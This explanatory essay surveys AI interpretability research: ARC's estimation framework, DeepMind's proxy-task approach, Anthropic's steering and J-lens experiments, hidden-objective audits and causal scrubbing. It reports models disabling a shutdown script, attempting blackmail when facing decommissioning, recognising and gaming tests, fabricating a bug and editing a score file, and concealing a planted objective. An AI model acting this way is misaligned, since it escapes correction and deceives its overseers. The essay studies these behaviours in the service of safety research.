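Until 2025, ARC had no way to tell whether its estimates were good enough. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC adopted random sampling as the benchmark through the matching sampling principle (MSP). This lets ARC judge an estimate only by how accurate it is for the computing time it uses, without deciding which abstract properties an ideal estimator should have.

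Let M be a network architecture and θ its parameters. The network takes two inputs, a *context* c and a string x, both made of random bits, and outputs a number. M can begin with a component that turns these bits into realistic inputs. For safety work, M would also include the catastrophe detector, so that an output of 1 means a catastrophe. For a given context c, let μ(c) be the true average and V(c) the variance of the output over all x.

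The MSP then states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every setting of the parameters θ there is advice π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G takes (θ, π, c, ε) as input and runs in time at most proportional to (1/ε²) × the time needed to run M once.
2. Averaged over random contexts c, the squared error (G − μ(c))² is at most ε² times the average of V(c).
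3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions match the running time and error of averaging the network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as running the network on 10,000 inputs. If the output is 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, V is about 0.25, so the typical error can be at most about 0.01 × √0.25 = 0.005.

Without the context c, the principle would be trivial, because the advice could contain the network's average output and G could copy it without using anything else about the network. With a context, the advice has to be fixed before c is chosen. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, too many for the advice to list an answer for each, so it has to describe the network in a way that helps G with whichever context is chosen.

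ARC doesn't require G to be accurate for every context. A context could be a complicated program that M then runs, and the advice, which can't depend on c, would contain nothing about that program. The MSP is worst-case over the parameters, since good advice has to exist even for the most misleading θ, but average-case over contexts and inputs. ARC describes the questions as not adversarially selected. Averaging is a limitation for safety, because the average error can be low even when the error in a very rare context is large, and a scheming model might wait for such a context.

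The average-case form for random networks is a special case of the same statement. If we leave θ empty and put the network's weights into c, G has to do well on average over random weights, with no advice that depends on them. ARC's results on random networks are of this type.

Another special case better shows how bold the full conjecture is. Let M be a general-purpose computer and θ any program that runs for at most a million steps. If the MSP is true, a single estimator can mechanistically estimate the average output of every such program, given advice about as long as the program itself. Such an estimator would also establish the MSP for all other architectures.

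ARC believes this because, if a network differs from the default estimate by more than chance would explain, something must be causing the difference. Suppose that a circuit takes 100 bits of input and mean propagation puts its average output at 0.5, but the true figure is 0.49. Sampling would detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs. The advice can include this fact, and G can use it to correct the estimate without running the circuit. Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The 49% then has no explanation, but if the advice states that the other 90 bits don't matter, G can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

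This example also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If G had time for just 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it would do only somewhat better than a sampler given the same time. ARC expects trained networks to contain much more structure than this example, and so expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to beat it comfortably on trained ones.

Matching sampling is useful for low probability estimation only if that expectation is right and it leads to an estimator that does better than sampling. Suppose that a network causes a catastrophe on one input in a hundred million, so that both its average output and its variance are about 10⁻⁸. With time for a million runs, the MSP allows a typical error of 10⁻⁷, ten times the quantity itself, so an estimate of zero would pass. It would keep passing at any budget up to about a hundred million runs, at which point sampling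 would start to find catastrophes too.

### Finding the advice, and trusting it

In the MSP, ARC claims that good advice exists, but developers also need a way to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called *train and explain*. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a string of random bits, or seed, into parameters θ. ARC claims that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed, runs in time at most proportional to T's, and outputs suitable advice. In ARC's pipeline, E would record the advice during training.

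Here the error bound is an average over seeds as well as contexts. The worst case is now taken over training algorithms instead of parameters, so a suitable E must exist for every T, but an unlucky run of T may still produce a network that G misjudges. If T and E both have unlimited computing power, this becomes the original MSP, since T can then find the worst possible parameters and E can find the most helpful advice. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining a model would take twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

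Neither version requires G to check that the advice is true. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm can detect this, but there may be no short way to demonstrate it from the finished network. The advice can then only state that the average is unusually high, and G has to use that statement without proof. ARC says that doing without such statements would mean letting G run longer by a factor of about the number of parameters, which would be impractical for a large model.

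Misleading arguments are usually easy to find for someone who looks for them, so this would be a fatal weakness if the model being explained wrote its own advice. Under train and explain, developers choose the explaining algorithm E, and ARC would have to prove, among other things, that its advice leads to accurate estimates. Trust therefore depends on E, which doesn't yet exist for any realistic network.

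### The undefined condition

The third condition requires G to be mechanistic, a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Without this condition, the MSP would be trivial, because random sampling meets the other two.

The intended difference is clear enough in particular cases, such as the earlier network that output 1 on all 100 inputs, but it can't be defined simply as a ban on randomness. Christiano and colleagues point out that a sampler could choose its test inputs with a fixed, complicated formula. This would almost certainly give similar answers without any randomness, but it would reveal just as little about why the network behaves as it does. As a rough test, ARC suggests avoiding both random samples and fixed samples that look random, though it says even this isn't entirely correct.

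Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference with a circuit that has been scrambled so that it computes the same outputs but its workings are unreadable. Sampling would work as well as before, because it doesn't use the workings, but proving that the circuit always outputs 1 would require unscrambling it first. They think a good heuristic argument is like a proof in that it has to identify the structure responsible for the behaviour.

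ARC also concedes that seeing a circuit output 1 on 1,000 random inputs is more convincing evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than a heuristic argument is, because sampling can't miss a key consideration. But sampling doesn't explain why the circuit outputs 1. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research. That may be true, but an outsider can't use those opinions to prove or refute the MSP.

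### Surprise accounting

ARC also scores explanations in a second way, which it uses to decide whether it fully understands a network. *Surprise accounting* measures how surprising a network's behaviour remains once someone has an explanation of it. Surprise is measured in bits, so that an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits: one bit for a correct guess about a fair coin, ten bits for ten correct guesses in a row. The formula from ARC is:

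total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term is meant to stop people from tailoring an explanation to the facts. Each time the explanation relies on something that could easily have been different, such as a weight being positive, that coincidence adds to the total.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs. It has a top half and a bottom half, which use the same inputs and feed into a final gate. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

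Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise drops to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. The total is now about 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also form a pattern across the two halves, which takes another 15 bits to describe. This pattern makes the halves tend to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%, but the total falls only from 107.25 bits to 107.17. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa, which takes 7 bits to describe. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this implies that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. No surprise remains in the behaviour, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

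The pattern of NOT gates, the intermediate step, is a true and necessary part of the final explanation, but on its own it scores less than a tenth of a bit. A researcher who used the score to guide the search might well have abandoned the pattern.

The same method can judge explanations that only list cases. If a network has memorised a set of unrelated facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation. If the network uses a general rule, an explanation that describes the rule should have lower total surprise than the table.

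ARC decides when to stop looking by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. In the example, ARC built the top half at random and made the bottom half its exact opposite, so it knows there is nothing more to find. For a trained network, ARC defines *full understanding* as a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Nobody can measure that number exactly, so deciding whether an explanation meets the definition takes some judgement.

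### A network with ten parameters

ARC believes it fully understands M₂,₂, a trained network from the AlgZoo collection. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and its task is to identify which is the second largest, meaning the smaller of the two. It has 10 parameters and two internal neurons, and it uses the same weights for each number. On inputs drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, it makes about one error in 13,000.

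The network outputs one score for each position and chooses the position with the higher score. To explain its accuracy, ARC looks at the difference Δ between the scores, which should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. The network's ReLUs divide the plane with axes x₀ and x₁ into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, Δ equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge.

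In four of the wedges, it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, and there the coefficients have to be almost equal, or the network will give the wrong answer when the inputs are close together. They match to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the network's dividing line is tilted slightly away from the true one. The two slivers between the lines make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000.

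The surprise of this explanation has three parts:

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 internal weights was larger or smaller than 1 | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient was larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients matched to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of 2 wedges | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The calculation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so the surprise left in the behaviour is close to zero. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The estimate also does very well by the standard of the MSP. It takes a few arithmetic operations, whereas measuring an error rate of 1 in 13,000 by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

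Because the explanation identifies what the weights need to do, ARC could also use it to write a version of the network by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1. This network gives the first position a score of x₁ − x₀ and the second a score of x₀ − x₁, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score and the accuracy is exactly 100%.

But the method amounts to checking the wedges one at a time, which works only because there are six. The number of regions grows exponentially as networks get deeper. If each extra step doubled it, twenty steps would multiply it by about a million, while the number of weights would grow far more slowly. Checking every region would then produce more bits of surprise than the weights contain. Since training can't have used more bits of optimisation than it takes to write down the weights, such an explanation could never count as full understanding.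 It would also take much longer than sampling. ARC already had to exploit approximate symmetries to explain a network with 32 parameters, and larger networks will need a method that finds and combines structure automatically.

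## The laboratories' case for partial accounts tested by experiment

ARC's most complete explanations cover networks with a few dozen parameters at most. Google DeepMind and Anthropic release vastly larger models, and they can't wait until a method can explain one in full. Researchers at both companies argue that they don't need a full explanation. They ask a narrow question about a model, predict what an experiment should show if their answer is right, and run the experiment.

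### A safety goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

DeepMind's team starts a project from what it calls a *North Star*, a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) go well. One example is to stop models from acting differently in tests. Nobody can measure progress on this for models that don't exist yet, so the team chooses a proxy task, such as taking a current model that behaves well because it recognises tests and suppressing that behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that success on a good proxy task should make the researchers believe they are closer to the North Star. The team then tries the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning (its *chain of thought*), training a probe or adding a steering vector, and develops something new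 only if these fail.

Sometimes the easiest method doesn't involve the model's internals at all. The team studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving a series of maths problems on a computer. A message warned the model that it would shut down when it asked for the next problem, before it had finished the series. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested confusion rather than self-preservation, since it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. The researchers tested this by adding to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied.

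That explanation was quick to find and easy to test, but it covers one model in one scenario. Palisade, an AI safety research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Other projects do need access to internals. Two researchers supervised by the team wanted to control what a model learns when every training example contains a misleading cue, without changing the examples. For instance, a capable model might notice hints that it is in a training environment. After several failed attempts, the researchers found they could do this by ablating the activations for unwanted concepts during training. This could prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.

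Nanda and colleagues base this approach on the premises that making AGI go well is the main priority and that their work should produce results within about ten years. They would work in roughly the same way if they had other goals. They think AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years and particularly value work that would be useful by then. But they would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they believe that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and that researchers take those steps faster when they can test their ideas.

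Christiano doesn't assume there is more time than this, and he puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. So the disagreement is partly about whether that chance is worth more than a series of smaller improvements that are much more likely to be ready in time.

DeepMind's team also thinks networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that matter for performance too. It says its change of direction doesn't depend on this view. Interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible part. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or to put a limit on how much it could matter. ARC can't ignore the tail, because it might cause a rare catastrophe.

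Nanda and colleagues see ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and claim that an additional researcher would probably do more good on proxy tasks. They don't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment. More controversially, they want to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks too. The team reached this view after months of reducing the error of sparse autoencoders without knowing what a smaller error would let anyone do.

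### What happened when Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic, whose alignment tests had stopped working on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model recognised them. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the solution as "incredibly stupid", which he means as praise. Researchers give the model two prompts, one suggesting that it is in a test and one suggesting that it is talking to a real user. If the activations are a_test and a_real, the steering vector is

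v = a_test − a_real.

During the alignment tests, the researchers replace an activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change. If v represents the model's recognition that it is being tested, the model should respond more as it would to a real user.

Anthropic tried other vectors too. Hua, a researcher outside the company working on similar experiments, reports that Anthropic first looked at how the model's internals changed during the later stages of training and found that several SAE features related to evaluations became more active. Steering against these features, or against the difference between prompts that announced a real and a fictional scenario, made the model less likely to say that it was in a test. According to Nanda and colleagues, the simple vector from a single pair of prompts worked best and produced the rise in measured misalignment to roughly 8%.

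Subtracting the vector might have caused that rise in bad behaviour instead of revealing it, because the vector might contain something besides recognition of tests, such as concepts related to misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they call it an important confounder. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team, told them that many steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail. So the effect on misbehaviour depends on which vector researchers choose, even among vectors that stop the model from mentioning tests.

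Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, is also cautious. It says that recognising tests influenced some of the model's behaviour even when the model didn't mention it, but that Anthropic doesn't understand the mechanism. The result doesn't have to involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Every time Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition, Sonnet 4.5 was still at least about as aligned as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually more aligned.

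Anthropic also checked whether the features' activity could predict which individual responses would be misaligned, and found that it did so only slightly better than chance. Steering can still have a large effect, because a strong push along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if that direction explains little of the ordinary variation between responses. But the weak prediction means Anthropic had found only a small part of what determines whether the model misbehaves.

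Results from a later model make the interpretation harder. Hua reports that steering Claude Opus 4.5 also made it mention tests less often, but had little effect on its rate of misaligned behaviour. Perhaps there was little hidden misbehaviour to reveal. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts that resembled its alignment tests, and Hua guesses that Opus 4.5 therefore relied less on the thought of a test to remind it to behave well. Or the steering may not have fully suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Hua wanted Anthropic to steer several layers at once until the model never mentioned being in a test. A commenter replied that the model might still recognise tests but stop mentioning them because the steering had suppressed something else, such as its willingness to say controversial things.

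A rise in misbehaviour under steering gives developers a reason to distrust a perfect score, but the absence of a rise is much harder to interpret. More generally, Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that even perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about its behaviour in the real world. Anthropic therefore also wants to see the model act in fully realistic, high-stakes scenarios. ARC would agree about the limits of contrived tests, but it doesn't think developers can stage all the scenarios that matter.

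### An audit with a known answer

Nobody knew Sonnet 4.5's true rate of misalignment, so nobody could check whether 8% was right. Researchers can avoid this problem with a *model organism*, a model they deliberately train to have a particular flaw.

Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it to treat *reward models*, which score a model's responses during training, as having certain biases, such as favoring responses that recommend bottled water or recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams of other researchers, who did not know the objective, then tried to discover it. Some had only *black-box* access, meaning that they could use the model but not look inside it, while others had *white-box* access, which includes the internals.

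The blinding makes this a much better test than asking researchers for an explanation when they already know the answer. Nanda and colleagues use the test to argue that a proxy task can measure understanding itself. They also say that sparse autoencoders are useful for extracting a hidden goal, because auditors can use them to discover concepts they did not think to look for.

But they doubt that the same methods would work on a goal that nobody had planted. A small fraction of the documents in the auditors' dataset were obviously suspicious because they came from the training that had created the hidden objective, and some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. A model that developed a goal by itself might have no such documents in its training data. The audit shows that blinded researchers can test interpretability methods against a known answer, but success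 in it is weaker evidence that the methods would find a real schemer.

### Anthropic's account of what a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a much broader claim. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that language models keep a small set of concepts, stored in a special format, that they can talk about and use in reasoning. The researchers compare this to *global workspace* theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

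Their main tool is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. A language model takes in and produces *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each layer has a vector of activations for each token. The J-lens turns such a vector into a ranked list of the tokens that the vector makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later.

To build it, the researchers measured how small changes to the vector h at layer ℓ affect the vectors in the final layer, both at the same position t and at later positions t′. They averaged these effects over positions and over 1,000 sample texts:

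J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token. Averaging over the 1,000 samples is meant to separate the model's general tendency to mention a spider, for example, from how it uses the concept in a particular text. Because of this averaging, an estimate based on the lens wouldn't count as mechanistic in ARC's sense, since it assumes that the effects in unseen texts resemble those in the samples.

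Each token corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the combinations of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers tested the claim mainly by swapping one concept for another. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows *spider* in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for *spider* and *ant*, swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model then answered 6. On 50 such questions, swaps with randomly chosen alternative concepts gave the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

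The swap might have worked only because the *spider* direction already contained some of the answer 8. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. They found directions for each concept without using the J-lens, split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and repeated the swaps. In one experiment the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and in the other it had to answer questions like the one about the spider.

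| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five outputs | New answer as the model's top output |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up 6–7% of the variation in the first experiment and about 10–15% in the second. Most of a concept's representation therefore lies outside the J-space, but the small part inside has most of the effect on these tasks. This is good evidence for a partial account, because the experiment could easily have shown that the part outside had most of the effect.

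The study also found tasks that don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped *Spanish* for *French* in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model had to break lines of text at about the right length. It clearly used the number of characters in a line, but no number appeared in the lens unless the researchers asked a question that depended on the character count.

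The account is far from exact. One experiment tested whether a single concept could serve many purposes, such as a country in questions about its capital, language and continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues think one reason may be that the lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that need several.

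### Using the lens to look for misbehaviour

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Sonnet 4.5 in one of Anthropic's blackmail tests. The model plays an assistant with access to a company's email, which shows that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed *leverage* and *threat*, along with *fake* and *fictional*. The researchers then ablated the directions for 28 tokens that suggested the scenario was artificial.

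Without the ablation, the model said in 71% of runs that it was being tested, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. With the ablation, it said so in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the remaining runs it still refused for ethical reasons, so recognising the test was only one cause of its good behaviour.

This experiment supports the earlier steering result using directions chosen in a different way, though some of the same doubts apply. The researchers selected the 28 tokens from those that appeared in the lens on the same six prompts they used for the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the list would work on other prompts. The samples are also small. If the runs were independent, 13 attempts in 180 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 12%, and zero attempts in 180 would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above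 about 1.7%. Samples of this size can reveal a common problem, but they provide almost no information about the very rare failures that ARC wants to estimate.

The researchers also applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective. The tokens *reward* and *bias* were among the lens's top 25 even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a version of the model without the objective. A simpler method, the *logit lens*, which reads the middle layers as though they were the last one, found neither token. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew what the objective was. An auditor who didn't would have seen these two words in a list with *assistant*, *chat* and *bot*, and might not have realised they mattered.

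Another model organism, created by MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become more broadly misaligned. When a user asked it for a function that checks credit card numbers, the lens showed *fake*, *secretly* and *fraud* at the start of its response. Across 40 ordinary programming requests, such words were common in the misaligned model and almost absent from a normal one. They did not appear on requests unrelated to programming.

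These words were already common after the model trained on documents about cheating, before it received any reward for cheating, so they may reflect what the model had read as well as what it was inclined to do. A developer could use the lens to choose models or transcripts for closer inspection, but these words alone wouldn't show that a model intended to deceive.

The researchers also used their account to change the model's behaviour. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. The first test measured whether the model admits to having fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating the directions for 176 tokens related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but had no effect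 on the original model. The second test measured whether the model would follow hidden instructions to deceive users. Training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and a similar ablation raised it only to 0.23. The ethical concepts in the J-space seem to explain nearly all of the improvement on the first test and part of it on the second.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists the outside experts the company invited to respond. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who both helped develop the workspace theory, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic was still revising its report while they discussed it with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. In at least one small independent check, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces an example on an open model.

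Gurnee and colleagues don't know how a concept enters the J-space, and they can't predict whether a given task will use it. Some of the lens's output makes no sense to them. A list of active words also doesn't show how the model combines them, so it might contain *user*, *deceive* and *developer* without revealing who is deceiving whom. The researchers don't think monitoring the J-space would catch every dangerous plan. The model can break lines at the right length without putting a number in the J-space, and it might similarly carry out a well-practised kind of misbehaviour without putting anything suspicious there.

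### Interpretability in safety reports

In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluations before release. It has continued to use them. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's internals, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of that part of the card.

The July study gives several examples from the audit that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed *panic* as the model changed its plan and *fake* as it began to describe the edit. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing it. The lens showed *manipulation* as the model typed the false values. A careful reader of the full transcripts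 could have caught both actions without the lens, but the lens adds some evidence that the model represented the actions as deceptive when it took them.

That can change how developers interpret an incident. In an audit of Opus 4.5, the model searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress instead. While it was reading the results, the lens showed *fake*, *injection* and *fraud*. The model had apparently recognised them as a *prompt injection*, an attempt to manipulate a model through text that it reads, and left them out for that reason, although this doesn't excuse the invented progress. Without the lens, the omission might have looked like an attempt to conceal bad news about Anthropic.

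Nanda expects questions about why a model acted as it did to become important. If a model inserts a security vulnerability into monitoring code, its developers will need to know whether it was confused or malicious, and they may have to convince others before anyone responds properly. A partial account could be enough, because it only has to distinguish between the plausible explanations of one incident.

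DeepMind's team read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for the model's safety report. The team found that the model sometimes recognised tests and sometimes behaved oddly in ways the team describes as frustration, such as writing "My trust in reality is fading". Reading the transcripts did not require access to the model's activations.

### Adding up imperfect checks

The laboratories can fairly claim that incomplete understanding has already affected how they treat real models. Anthropic used it to learn that Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% on alignment tests was misleading, and called for more realistic tests. Anthropic later stopped training on prompts that resembled those tests, although Hua's account doesn't say that the steering result caused this. Nanda and colleagues also mention probes that help to detect misuse. But Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5 and described it as very likely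 one of the most trustworthy systems available. The result's effect on what the company said about its evidence is therefore clearer than any effect on the decision to release.

None of these methods has to catch every problem alone. Nanda and colleagues no longer think that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. Either kind of evidence can mislead, so they test hypotheses and combine several sources of evidence. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the J-lens alongside other auditing tools.

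A second check helps less if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. Suppose that two checks each miss 1 in 5 dangerous models. If their failures are independent, together they will miss only 1 in 25. If they fail on the same models, developers using both checks will still miss 1 in 5.

The methods in the hidden-objective audit differ enough that their failures are plausibly somewhat independent. A search of the training data might find a suspicious document even if the J-lens shows nothing, and the lens might reveal a concept that no document mentions. By contrast, the J-lens and a steering vector for test recognition both depend on the model representing the relevant concept along a direction that researchers can find. A misaligned habit that doesn't use such a concept could escape both, as could a model whose training had taught it to hide from its developers' checks. ARC would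 want to deduce from the model's structure whether the failures are independent, whereas the laboratories have to judge this from experience with models they have studied.

### How the laboratories differ

DeepMind's team wants a proxy task to guide most projects from the start. Researchers may explore, but the team aims to have them stop after about two weeks and look for an objective test of what they have found. If they find none, they should usually move on. Lindsey's team at Anthropic spends longer following its curiosity. It finds objective tasks useful for checking an idea at the end but not especially helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

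The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model attempted blackmail more often. Nanda and colleagues count this as a proxy task "in a sense", but say that optimising for it would have been a mistake. Researchers who kept adjusting a vector until it produced more blackmail would no longer be measuring the model's own tendency to misbehave.

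Researchers on Lindsey's team began another project by asking what the "Assistant", the character a chat model plays, actually is. After a month or two without a clear goal, they found a direction that seemed to represent it. They arrived at a practical test only after finding it. The test was whether holding the model close to that direction would make it harder for users to bypass its safeguards. Under DeepMind's usual rules, they would probably have stopped before reaching that test. Nanda and colleagues accept that Lindsey's team has good reasons to work differently. It has excellent judgement about what to explore, and it is often among the first to study a new model's internals, where there is more left to discover.

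The two groups also value understanding for different reasons. Nanda and colleagues think most facts about today's models won't be directly useful for safety, and that studying them is valuable mainly because it shows which methods work. In the July study, Gurnee and colleagues propose a general account of how language models organise their reasoning, relate it to theories of the human mind, and ask why models would develop such an organisation. They don't claim to have reverse-engineered the models, but they are trying to explain something that would be worth knowing even if it had no immediate use.

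## The case for full understanding by humans

DeepMind's team has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, but some researchers still think full reverse-engineering is the right goal. Leo Gao defends it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he says is his own opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

His main argument is that knowing how a model works can help answer questions that its behaviour can't, such as whether it is scheming. He compares this to debugging a program. Print statements each reveal a little about what the program is doing, and the picture a programmer slowly builds from them may still be misleading. With a debugger, the programmer can look at the program's state directly and discover several wrong assumptions at once.

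Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply then. Developers who know why an alignment method works can better predict which changes would break it. By contrast, nobody knew the mechanism behind Anthropic's steering result on Sonnet 4.5, so Hua could only guess why it largely disappeared in Opus 4.5. Gao says many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

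### Olah's hopes and what became of them

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, described a similar goal in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He wanted to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie", which good average performance on test inputs can't establish. He suggested that a complete list of a model's features might let researchers go through everything the model could do, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

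He wanted to start from features and circuits because it is easy to find false support for a plausible guess. For example, a vision model might detect snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and combine them into a dog-head detector only in the next. A probe trained on the earlier layer would still recognise dog heads very accurately, so a researcher who expected a dog-head detector there would wrongly think they had found one.

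Olah saw two main obstacles. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call *superposition*, so each neuron takes part in representing several features. Large models also have too many features for anyone to study one at a time. He hoped that features would fall into organised families and recur across models. He preferred humans to do the analysis if possible, partly because developers might not be able to trust an AI to audit other AIs.

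Anthropic has since traced circuits in its production models, but the results are much less complete than Olah hoped. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that the method doesn't fully explain how the model decides which earlier tokens to use, and that researchers have to repeat the analysis for each prompt to get a clean circuit. Gao still counts this work as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to handle frontier models. But explaining how a model handles one prompt doesn't establish what it will never do.

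### Causal scrubbing

DeepMind's team changed direction partly because it couldn't tell what its technical progress was good for. Gao thinks work toward full understanding gives researchers surprisingly good feedback, even without a precise definition of that goal. For instance, researchers can write down when a feature should be active, replace its real activations with ones predicted from that description, and measure how much worse the model performs.

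For circuits, he wants a test at least as strict as *causal scrubbing*, which the AI safety group Redwood Research introduced in 2022. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses the example of a small network that takes three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The test works as follows:

1. A researcher states a precise hypothesis. Here it is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number are irrelevant.
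2. The algorithm replaces each activation with one from a randomly chosen input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the activation of A can come from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The activation of C can come from any input.
3. It makes all these replacements together, working back from the output, and repeats the process for many inputs.
4. The researcher compares the network's performance with what it was before. A correct hypothesis should leave it unchanged. A score of 100% means no loss of performance, and 0% means the network does no better than if someone had shuffled the correct answers.

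The replacements are real activations because setting a component to zero or to its average can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

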